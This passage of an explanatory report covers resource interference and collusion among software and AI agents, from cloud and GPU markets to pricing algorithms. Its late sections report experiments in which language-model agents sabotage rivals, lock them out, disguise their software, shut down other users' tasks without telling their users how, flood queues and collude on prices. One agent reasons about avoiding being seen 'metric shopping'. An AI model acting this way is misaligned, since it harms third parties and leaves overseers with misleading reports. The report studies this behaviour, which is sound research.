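| Laboratory, machines free to move between cores | Up to 60% |
| Amazon's cloud, best of nine servers | 13% |
| Amazon's cloud, average of nine servers | 6% |

The researchers rented both the attacking machine and its victim on Amazon's cloud, so they attacked no other customer. They had also chosen a program unusually sensitive to the cache. In the laboratory, seven ordinary test programs gained an average of 3.4 percentage points. On the Amazon server where the sensitive program gained 13%, two of the ordinary programs ran more slowly under the attack.

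Even a small improvement can be worth having when customers pay by the hour. A 6% gain on a 1,000-hour job saves nearly 60 hours of rent, and sending the extra requests took less than 1% of a processor. The neighbour loses much more. In one laboratory run, a website served only 1,995 of the 3,000 requests it was sent each second. Its owner would have lost a third of the traffic and might also have had to pay for the extra load. The two customers compete only for the server and need not be in the same line of business. This is interference because the extra requests would be pointless if the neighbour were gone.

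The attacker doesn't need to know what the neighbour's machine is doing. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that it may only need to watch whether its own program speeds up. A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for finishing jobs cheaply would receive that signal, but it would first have to try sending requests to a stranger's website, which it is unlikely to do by accident. A language-model agent could work out from a description of how the server is shared that such requests might speed up its own program.

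Customers can protect themselves by renting a whole server, which costs much more. The cloud company can also give each customer a fixed share and leave any unused part idle, so that slowing a neighbour frees up nothing. That removes the reward but wastes capacity. A cheaper option is to run clashing programs on different processors or at different times. Blocking the attack is difficult because the requests look like ordinary visits. These experiments used a small, cheap type of machine from 2012, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an attacker would gain on a current server.

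### Exaggerating needs to a scheduler

Companies and universities often pool their computers into clusters. A program called a scheduler decides whose job runs next, and it often relies on what users say they need.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to share several resources at once, such as processors and memory, designed to stop users from gaming it. The paper describes two real cases of gaming. A cloud provider set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, called map and reduce. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work under the reduce quota. A search company provided dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, so users ran useless loops to raise that figure.

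The first trick got around a limit, much as ticket brokers do with extra accounts. The loops were closer to interference, because they kept machines from colleagues who might have needed them for real work.

A user can also take capacity directly from another user by lying about what their tasks need. Suppose two users share a cluster with 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and each of their tasks needs one processor and two gigabytes. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, so each user runs 25 and half the processors sit idle. The scheduler is designed to keep as much of the cluster busy as possible. If the first user claims to need two processors per task, 50 of that user's tasks appear to fill the cluster, and the second user gets nothing.

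Under dominant resource fairness, a user's dominant share is the largest share they hold of any one resource. Someone with 20% of the processors and 25% of the memory has a dominant share of 25%. The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share, which keeps these shares roughly equal. Overstating a need can make a user's share look larger than it is, so the scheduler stops giving that user tasks sooner.

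| First user's claim per task | Tasks for each user when the scheduler maximises use | Tasks for each user under dominant resource fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 2 GB (true) | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 2 processors, 2 GB | 50 and 0 | 25 and 25 |
| 3 processors, 2 GB | 25 and 25 | 20 and 30 |

A well-judged lie doubles the work the first user gets done under the old rule but gains nothing under the new one. A bigger lie under the new rule loses that user five tasks.

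Ghodsi and colleagues show that users can still gain by lying under an arrangement economists might prefer, in which every user gets an equal slice of each resource and can then trade. In their example, a user who claimed to need twice as much memory per task as they really did increased their share of the processors from 55% to 60%. Measuring what tasks use would expose such false claims, but not the loops at the search company, since those did use the processors.

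The same problem occurs on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. *Themis* (2019) proposed a scheduler for such clusters, partly in response to operators who said that applications request more than they need. The operators monitored usage and took back idle GPUs. Themis relies on each application to report how an allocation would affect its finishing time, and uses an auction intended to make honest reporting the application's best strategy.

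Clusters that mix old and new GPUs are harder to protect from users who lie to get a larger share. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2024) proves that no sharing rule can maximize efficiency while also guaranteeing that nobody envies another user's share and nobody gains by lying. Its example can be read as two users sharing one old GPU and one new one. The new GPU is twice as fast as the old one for user A and four times as fast for user B. The most efficient division without envy gives A the old GPU and a quarter of the new one. If A claims that the new GPU is three times as fast, A's share of it rises to a third. A then gets 11% more work done, B gets 11% less, and the cluster's total output falls.

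In practice, users may not know enough to lie well. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) makes this point about clusters where jobs come and go. Under the rule it studies, lying can speed up a user's job, but the best lie depends on how many other jobs are running. For example, a job might need one unit of one resource and half a unit of another, and compete with jobs that have the opposite needs. Claiming two-thirds of a unit instead of a half speeds the job up by 12.5% if it has one such competitor, but slows it down by 25% if it has two. That risk should deter someone who submits a job now and then, but an agent that submits thousands could learn to estimate how busy the cluster is and adjust its claims.

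### What Amazon's spot market rewarded

A customer that wants machines to itself can usually rent them in three ways. On-demand machines have a set price and require no long commitment, but they may be unavailable. A reservation secures capacity for months or years in return for a commitment to pay. Spot machines are spare capacity that the cloud company sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists GPUs on all three terms from more than 35 providers.

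Amazon's spot market began in 2009 as a kind of auction. Each customer named the most it would pay, and everyone running a given type of machine paid the same current price. If that price rose above a customer's limit, Amazon shut the customer's machine down, so one customer's higher bid could end another's running job.

Using this against a competitor was expensive. Suppose there are 100 spot machines at 30 cents an hour. Firm A has 80, and firm B has 20 and will pay up to 50 cents. To push B out, A has to take all 100 machines at just above 50 cents, so its bill rises from $24 an hour to a little over $50. This is ordinary competition if A needs the 20 extra machines. Otherwise, stopping B's work has to be worth about $26 an hour to A, which might be true briefly before a deadline both firms are trying to meet.

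In late 2017 Amazon changed spot pricing so that prices moved gradually with longer-term supply and demand. Amazon now interrupts spot customers mainly when it needs the capacity back, and a rival can no longer trigger an interruption by bidding more. Firm A could still try to cause interruptions by renting large numbers of on-demand machines, but it would pay full price for them and couldn't choose whose spot machines Amazon reclaimed.

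### GPU supply in late 2026

For much of 2026, buyers struggled to find GPUs. In October, Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, described rivals forming alliances to get them. Even Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, became more expensive. The price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 华尔街见闻's *硅谷AI现状*. On the trading platform Ornn, the H100's hourly price rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, and companies that could not get newer chips were reportedly turning to older ones (정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

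EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 GPU with a median of $3.53 in providers' advertisements.

The market loosened in November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. SpaceX, which rents GPUs to AI companies, cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX. Both details come from a SemiAnalysis report summarised in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX was offering the H200s to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below that week's market price. This implies a market price of about $6.50, still above the $4.56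 on Ornn in September.

Some buyers were still short of computing capacity. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes firms that lease capacity and resell it, some of which could no longer find enough. In early December, Aran Khanna said that getting Nvidia's B300 chips took a two-year commitment with 25% to 30% paid upfront (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Khanna runs Archera, which insures such commitments, so he has a reason to emphasise how onerous they are.

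### Hoarding and denial

A company that fears a shortage will reserve more than it needs, much as learner drivers booked tests before they had started lessons. Brokers described AI developers renting out their excess capacity in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that one of the sellers was a well-known startup that earned tens of millions of dollars a month and had not run out of money. Developers had signed long contracts to be sure of getting chips, and they still had to pay when training paused.

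This kind of hoarding leaves less for others, but its documented motive is to avoid running short. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) suggests enormous waste, but it is an opinion article, and even an accurate figure would not explain why the chips were idle.

Buying GPUs to keep them from a competitor would be interference, but there is little public evidence of it. In the closest case in the 2026 reporting, 华尔街见闻 relays that Meta refused to sell computing power to Anthropic after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for it. Meta may have needed the chips itself.

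Large AI companies have made it harder for small ones to rent computing power. As they reserved capacity, some cloud providers began asking startups for contracts lasting several years, prepayments of up to 30% and a guarantor. This resembles raising rivals' costs, but the large companies had an obvious use for the machines. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's computing deals at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, which would be hard to explain as an attempt to hinder startups.

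Withholding GPUs from competitors would also be expensive. At $5 per GPU per hour, leaving 50,000 H200s idle would give up $250,000 an hour, or about $2.2 billion a year, and competitors could still rent chips elsewhere. SpaceX develops AI models too, yet its May agreement with Anthropic covered 220,000 GPUs. It presumably valued the rent more than the chance to hold a competitor back. Withholding could become worthwhile if one company controlled most of the supply of a chip that nobody could replace quickly.

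Users can also hoard GPUs on a smaller scale without a contract. When on-demand GPUs sell out, a script that keeps requesting one is more likely to get the next machine that comes free, like the bots that watch for cancelled driving tests. Its owner may then be reluctant to give the machine up, since keeping an H100 idle for 14 hours overnight at $2.74 an hour costs about $38, which may be less than the cost of an engineer waiting for one the next morning. Such scripts are easy to write, but without public figures on their use, any estimate of how much they worsen shortages would be speculation.

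### Whether agents buy computing power

Scripted agents have rented servers for years, commonly adding machines when a website gets busy and releasing them when traffic falls. Language-model agents can probably do this too. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* offers GPUs by the hour, ready in about 90 seconds, and its product list includes "API & MCP". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, so an agent with an account and a budget could rent a GPU without a person approving the purchase. The listing is evidence that a seller wants such customers, but it doesn't show how many it has.

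People still negotiate the largest deals. Clark and colleagues describe executives stepping in personally, and few companies would let an agent sign a two-year contract with a quarter of the money due upfront. For now, agents are more likely to compete for hourly rentals and for time on machines their companies already have.

### Who controls the machine and who pays

| | Hijacked server | Shared server or cluster | Capacity for sale |
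|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machine | The miner that last removed its rival | The operator, through its scheduler | The customer, for as long as its contract allows |
| Who can see interference | The rival miner, but the owner may see only a busy processor | The operator can compare claims with use, but an attack through a neighbour looks like normal traffic | The seller sees the orders but not the motive |
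| Who bears the cost | The rival loses income and the owner pays for the mining | Other users, and the operator through wasted capacity | Other buyers through higher prices, and the hoarder through rent on idle machines |

Of these people, a cluster's operator is in the best position to act, because it can see what users claim and write the rule that rewards or punishes exaggeration. A cloud company can change its rules too, but fixed shares would leave some of its capacity idle. The owner of a hijacked server has no reason to care which miner wins and can end the contest by removing both. A website owner whose neighbour is sending it extra work has a harder problem, because the website's records show the requests but not that they make another customer's program run faster.

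## Price setting: when agents collude instead of fighting

Two neighboring shops can both do well if they both keep their prices high, whereas a mining program gains nothing from sharing a hijacked server with a rival. Because the shops reset their prices every day, each can also respond to what the other did the day before. Harming a rival can then also serve to punish it for undercutting.

### A price cut and its punishment

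Suppose two online shops sell the same lamp and pay $10 for each one. Every day 100 customers will pay up to $20 and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If the shops compete in whole dollars, they push the price down to $11 and each earns a profit of $50 a day. If both charge $20, each earns $500.

A shop that cuts its price to $19 gets all 100 customers and makes $900 that day, a gain of $400. Suppose the rival responds by charging $11 the next day, the first shop has to match it, and both then go back to $20. The day at $11 costs the first shop $450, which is more than it gained. The rival also loses $450 by punishing, but it gets the high price back. Leaving aside any preference for early profits over later ones, undercutting fails to pay when

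one-time gain < profit lost per round of punishment × rounds of punishment

Collusion is harder with more shops. With four, each makes $250 a day at $20. Undercutting gains a shop $650, and each day of punishment at $11 costs it $225, so the punishment has to last three days to outweigh the gain. With ten shops, it has to last nine days.

A shop would still prefer to have no rival, since it would then make $1,000 a day. That is $950 more than it makes under competition, but only $500 more than it makes when both charge $20, so collusion roughly halves the reward for getting rid of the rival. In a price war where both shops charge $9, each loses $50 a day and gives up the $500 it could have made. If the rival holds out for 60 days, the war costs the survivor $33,000, which takes 66 days alone to earn back, so the war loses money if another shop opens sooner.

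### Algorithms that learn to punish

Pricing programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers of similar products, each run by Q-learning, the form of reinforcement learning that Byrd used in his spoofing study. In every period, the two programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. They had access to the previous period's prices but had no information about demand and could not send messages. They chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less.

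The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose above the competitive level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was 85% across 1,000 runs of the experiment they studied most closely. For the lamp shops, that would mean making $432.50 a day out of a possible $500.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. To test this, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first ended up worse off, typically by 3% to 4% of its total profit. When the sellers could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, most of the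 extra profit disappeared.

The main doubt is how long agents take to learn to collude. At a typical setting, the sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle into stable behavior, which is about 97 years if they change prices hourly, or ten days if they change them every second. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they chose algorithms that learn slowly, and note that prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its agent in a simulation before using it. But how each pair coordinated depended on its history, so an agent trained with one partner might not coordinate with another.

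Both sellers also used the same algorithm with the same settings. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that other algorithms, or mixtures of them, can make a market more competitive, and that theorists have not agreed on which outcome to expect.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software probably uses some form of reinforcement learning. Its developers say that most stations that buy it let it set prices without human intervention, which makes it an agent. German stations' prices are public, so each station's software can track its neighbours' prices continuously.

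Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving.

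A station might adopt software because its business is changing anyway, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices help their stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The method works only if the brands that encouraged adoption did not change anything else that affected margins.

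The pattern across local markets is harder to explain without collusion. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, although software that only predicted demand better should have helped there too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. That resembles the punishment in the simulations. However, Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm. They also could not see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program.

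### What the law can reach

Courts can easily apply price-fixing law to software that carries out an agreement between people. In *United States v. David Topkins* (2015), the defendant, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. The sellers had agreed on prices for certain posters, and Topkins wrote code that made his pricing software follow the agreement. The software was scripted and the crime was the agreement, so it made little difference that a program changed the prices.

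RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that helps landlords decide what rent to charge. Critics said that the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, so they could keep rents up without speaking to each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the software company as the hub. However, some landlords may have reviewed the software's recommendations before using them, in which case the software was an adviser and not an agent.

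The US government sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025, which the court approved in May 2026. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to set rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices among competitors, ProPublica reported, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it does. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025).

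Other parts of the dispute have gone on longer. Several landlords have settled with the government, most recently Willow Bridge in July, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. A group of states told the court in September that the federal deal did not end their own claims. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters. The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny the allegations, and the court did not rule on them, so the settlements leave open whether sharing software in this way is illegal.

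Neither case covers sellers like the pair Calvano and colleagues studied, which made no agreement and shared no private data. Clark and Ershov write that in most countries, a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, even if the software learns to keep prices high. They suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that retaliate against a price cut. An algorithm that merely matches competitors' prices might fail such a test too, so regulators would have to decide how much retaliation is normal.

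### Speculators that hold back

Traders with private information can also gain by competing less. Suppose two speculators learn that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But a speculator who buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 makes $20,250, so each is tempted to cheat.

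Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning agents in a market of this kind, along with a market maker and other investors. The agents learned to restrain their trading, but how they learned this depended on how noisy the market was, meaning how much of the trading was unrelated to the share's value.

In a quiet market, the two agents used punishment to sustain collusion. Neither could see the other's orders, but each could see when the price had moved further than it should have. When the researchers pushed the price well away from its usual level, both agents traded aggressively for about two periods and then held back again. They ignored small movements. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, and the collusion disappeared when the researchers hid past prices from them.

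In a noisy market, the agents held back without any punishment because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". After a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck, an agent stops placing large orders and never finds out that they are usually profitable. A lucky win has no such lasting effect, because the agent repeats the order until its average profit comes down. Over time, both agents drop the aggressive strategies.

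Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. For the quiet market, this is mostly a dispute about the word "collusion", since the agents there keep profits high by punishing each other, which is what economists usually mean by the term. The objection is stronger for the noisy market. Calvano and colleagues would count that result as a failure to find the best strategy, and a firm with a better algorithm could exploit it. Dou and colleagues reply that no firm would want to use a better algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would vanish. That seems optimistic, since trading firms spend heavily to be a few millionths of a second faster than each other.

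Learning was even slower here than in Calvano and colleagues' market, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, that is about eight months to 1,600 years. A more immediate risk may be that firms build their agents on the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that such agents may make the same mistakes, in which case one trader's errors may not cancel out another's.

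In later work, the same researchers gave the agents the ability to plan ahead. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how, in a market where some investors follow trends, the agents learned to respond to good news with a joint "pump and dump", without communicating. In Mizuta's work, a single program had discovered the same kind of scheme.

The scheme is hard to sustain. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that once the price is far too high, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others, and if the price never gets that high, there is little profit to withhold from an agent that cheats. The agents still sustained the scheme when there were enough trend followers. Goldstein argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because an algorithm doesn't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That may be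 true of the algorithm, but the other investors in the simulation are equations, and real trend followers might stop buying after losing money a few times.

### Language models as sellers

A language-model agent can learn that high prices are profitable from training text about cartels, without playing millions of rounds. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as five sellers and five buyers, trading metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, the sellers could message each other.

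| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk to each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but made less money because buyers refused many of the offers. Profits varied a lot between sessions, so the difference in profit could be chance. The researchers also tried a message in which the chief executive threatened to shut down agents that did not keep their margins up. This raised prices far more than letting sellers talk did, and with the message in place, a monitor that threatened to revoke the sellers' licences no longer had any visible effect. However, the chief executive also said that management was scoring the average price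 of each agent's sales, so an agent that asked for too much and sold too little was doing roughly what management rewarded.

These were 2025 models, and results from newer ones suggest that high prices may not indicate collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated a classic experiment in which human traders quickly find the competitive price. None of the three models tested fully did so. By the last round, their prices were spread three to eight times as widely around the competitive price as those of human traders. GPT-5.4 agents often spent a round improving their offers by one cent at a time without making a deal. Agrawal and colleagues' study could count such one-cent changes as a signal to cooperate, but they may only reflect stubborn negotiating.

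Longer contests have produced clearer cases of collusion. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports that leading models independently formed what amounted to price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, where language-model agents run competing vending businesses, but the paper's own simulation produced the opposite result.

### Prices below cost

In Agent Bazaar, five firms run by the same language model sell one product for 365 simulated days. Each starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit plus $2 a day in overheads. Customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see, and a firm that runs out of money leaves the market permanently. The table shows the results when each customer compares three firms.

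| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms cut their prices below cost until most of them had failed, and the survivor then raised its price. The GPT-5.4 firms behaved similarly. This looks like predatory pricing, but it could also be a series of mistakes by agents reacting to the last price they saw. Each result comes from only three runs, or 15 firms. The Claude firms all survived without being told to cooperate. Whether they were colluding depends on how much of their margin went to overheads.

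The rules of these experiments explain much of the difference. Calvano and colleagues' sellers had a unit cost of 1 and could not charge less than about 1.43, so they could not drive each other out. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, each seller could sell only one lot a round, so undercutting could not win a second customer. A firm in Agent Bazaar could take its rivals' customers, bankrupt them, and then charge what it liked because no new firms replaced them. The model also matters, since the Claude firms behaved differently under the same rules.

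Karten and colleagues also told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost. When each customer saw only one firm, instructing three of the five was enough to prevent most bankruptcies. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of firms failed even if all of them had the instruction, perhaps because a price just above cost didn't cover overheads and unsold stock.

### When colluding pays better than fighting

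Collusion is easier with few sellers because fewer have to cooperate and each gains more from it. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. This decline is slower than the lamp shop example would suggest and slower than in most experiments with people, so regulators may underestimate the risk of collusion among agents in a market with four sellers.

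Collusion also requires sellers to expect to meet again and to care about future profit. On the last day before one of the lamp shops closes, undercutting earns $400 and nobody can punish it. An agent rewarded only for today's profit has the same incentive to undercut every day. When Calvano and colleagues made their sellers value the next period's profit at 35% of the current one's, the gain dropped to 16%, and most of that 16% could have come from the limited set of prices the sellers could choose from.

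Visible prices support collusion when rivals can see them, but they make undercutting more tempting when customers can see them too. If a lamp shop takes a week to notice that its rival is charging $19, the rival makes an extra $2,800 and the punishment has to last seven days instead of one. If only half of the shops' customers compared prices and the rest chose a shop at random, cutting the price to $19 would gain $175 instead of $400. Germany's public petrol prices help both drivers and stations, but the stations seem to have gained more where every station had the software.

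Finally, the sellers need to be able to share the profits. Two shops can both sell lamps every day. Only one agent can win a particular auction, but agents that meet often can take turns, as the two advertisers could by alternating in the top place at low bids. Sharing is least attractive when one seller can drive the other out of the market permanently and no new seller will replace it.

Collusion spares the competitor and moves the cost to counterparties, while a price war harms the competitor first and may harm customers later.

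| Case | Who pays |
|---|---|
| German petrol stations | Drivers |
| RealPage, if the allegations are true | Renters |
| Speculators in a quiet market | Mainly investors who trade without regard to news about the share |
| Speculators in a noisy market | Mainly people whose trades have nothing to do with its value |
| Speculators that plan ahead | Investors who follow trends |
| Language-model sellers in auctions | Buyers, and the sellers themselves when they price too high to sell |
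| Agent Bazaar | The owners of bankrupt firms, then customers of the survivor |

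## Experiments with language-model agents in conflict

In most of the pricing experiments, a language-model seller could hurt a rival only by undercutting it. Researchers have also given such agents the means to lock a rival out of a machine, crowd it out of a queue or take its resources, to see whether they would do so without being told to. The main source is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), which tested only Anthropic's own Claude models.

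### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's largest test of conflict put three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python software, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language from the other two. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The software could end up in only one language, so at most one copy could finish its job. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

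Agents running on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another, though nobody had suggested any interference. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

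The 98% figure understates how much force Mythos 5 used. In some of its runs, one agent won by force and only later restored the others' access. That may be enough on a server, where the losing agents can resume their work. But if an agent locked a rival out of a ticket sale and restored its access an hour later, the tickets would already be sold.

Some truces would also cause trouble in a market. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the software's performance in each language and let the winner keep it. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. A firm would not want its purchasing agent to give up a contract this way, and competitors' agents would be colluding if they privately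 agreed who would get which customer.

The agents fought because they had contradictory orders, and none earned anything by winning. Such orders are usually a mistake within one company, where the right response is to ask a person. But they are normal between competitors, since two agents told to buy the last seat can't both succeed, so the test is more relevant to markets than it first appears. However, the agents also had administrator rights on the machine they were fighting over, which an exchange or ticket site would not give its customers. The closest real market is cryptomining on hijacked servers, where malware removes rival miners in much the same way.

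### Taking a resource that is already in use

The server agents were provoked by rivals that kept undoing their work, but *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such provocation. Each agent received an ordinary task that needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, GPU memory or a meeting room. The agent had enough control of the system to end the other task, but it had no information about who owned that task or whether it was allowed to interfere. The researchers built 268 of these cases and tested 17 models.

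In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the other agent failed. A separate model read the full record of each run and judged that the agent had interfered deliberately in 57.1% of runs, including some where the interference didn't succeed. The researchers checked 50 of these judgments by hand and found 98% correct.

In one case, GPT-5.5 needed a GPU for a training job and shut down a program that was using it to serve another language model. In another, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free a room for a client meeting. Both agents told their users that the task was done, but not how they had done it. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it.

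Telling the agent to leave existing tasks alone made takeovers less common but did not end them, while telling it that it could stop programs on the machine made takeovers more common.

This is the most direct evidence that current agents will interfere without being asked, at least when something blocks their task. The researchers designed every case around a conflict, so the 44.5% figure doesn't estimate how often agents interfere in everyday use. It also doesn't show that the agents were trying to beat anyone. They may have treated the other task as an obstacle without considering its owner, though the owner would have lost just as much either way.

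Agents can be surprisingly passive when nothing is in their way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a machine, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents caused a lot of damage, but people prompted most of what they did. Left alone, they rarely took the initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions. Two of them ran on Opus 4.6, one of the models that fought hardest on Anthropic's server. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the server agents had a definite job and could see what was stopping them from finishing it. Most market agents would be in the same position.

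### Flooding a queue without meaning any harm

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests. That is more than twice as many requests per place as on Britain's driving test website.

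A program that makes 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so 22 of them would make about 2.4 million. Each agent is only trying to get its own job in sooner but, as with extra requests in a ticket sale, it can do so only by taking capacity from the others. The flood of requests is therefore interference, even though no agent aims to harm the others.

Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so we can't use the figure of 117 to work out how many jobs they lost by flooding it with requests. This experiment applies to real markets more easily than the server fight does, because any customer can send a booking site or ticket seller more requests without special access. A charge for each request or a limit on the number of requests would have changed which strategies benefited the agents, but they seem to have faced neither.

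Agents may crowd each other out simply because they can't tell how much there is to share. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes seven small language models that repeatedly chose whether to try for a resource with room for one to six of them. None had information about the capacity or the number of competitors. As the title indicates, more sophisticated agents could leave the group worse off, though these models were tiny by 2026 standards, with at most 410 million parameters.

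### Apples, energy and GPU hours

The classic test of whether scarcity makes agents attack each other used reinforcement learning. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each apple earned a reward of 1 and grew back after a set time. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, and an agent that was hit twice disappeared from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earned no reward itself, so the only reason to do it was to collect apples without competition.

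The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a beam hit removed a rival. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired the beam more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

Simple arithmetic shows why both should matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples a minute, and removing its rival for a minute takes six seconds of aiming, during which the agent picks none.

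| Apples growing per minute | Picked per minute with a rival | Picked per minute alone | Net gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | −1 |

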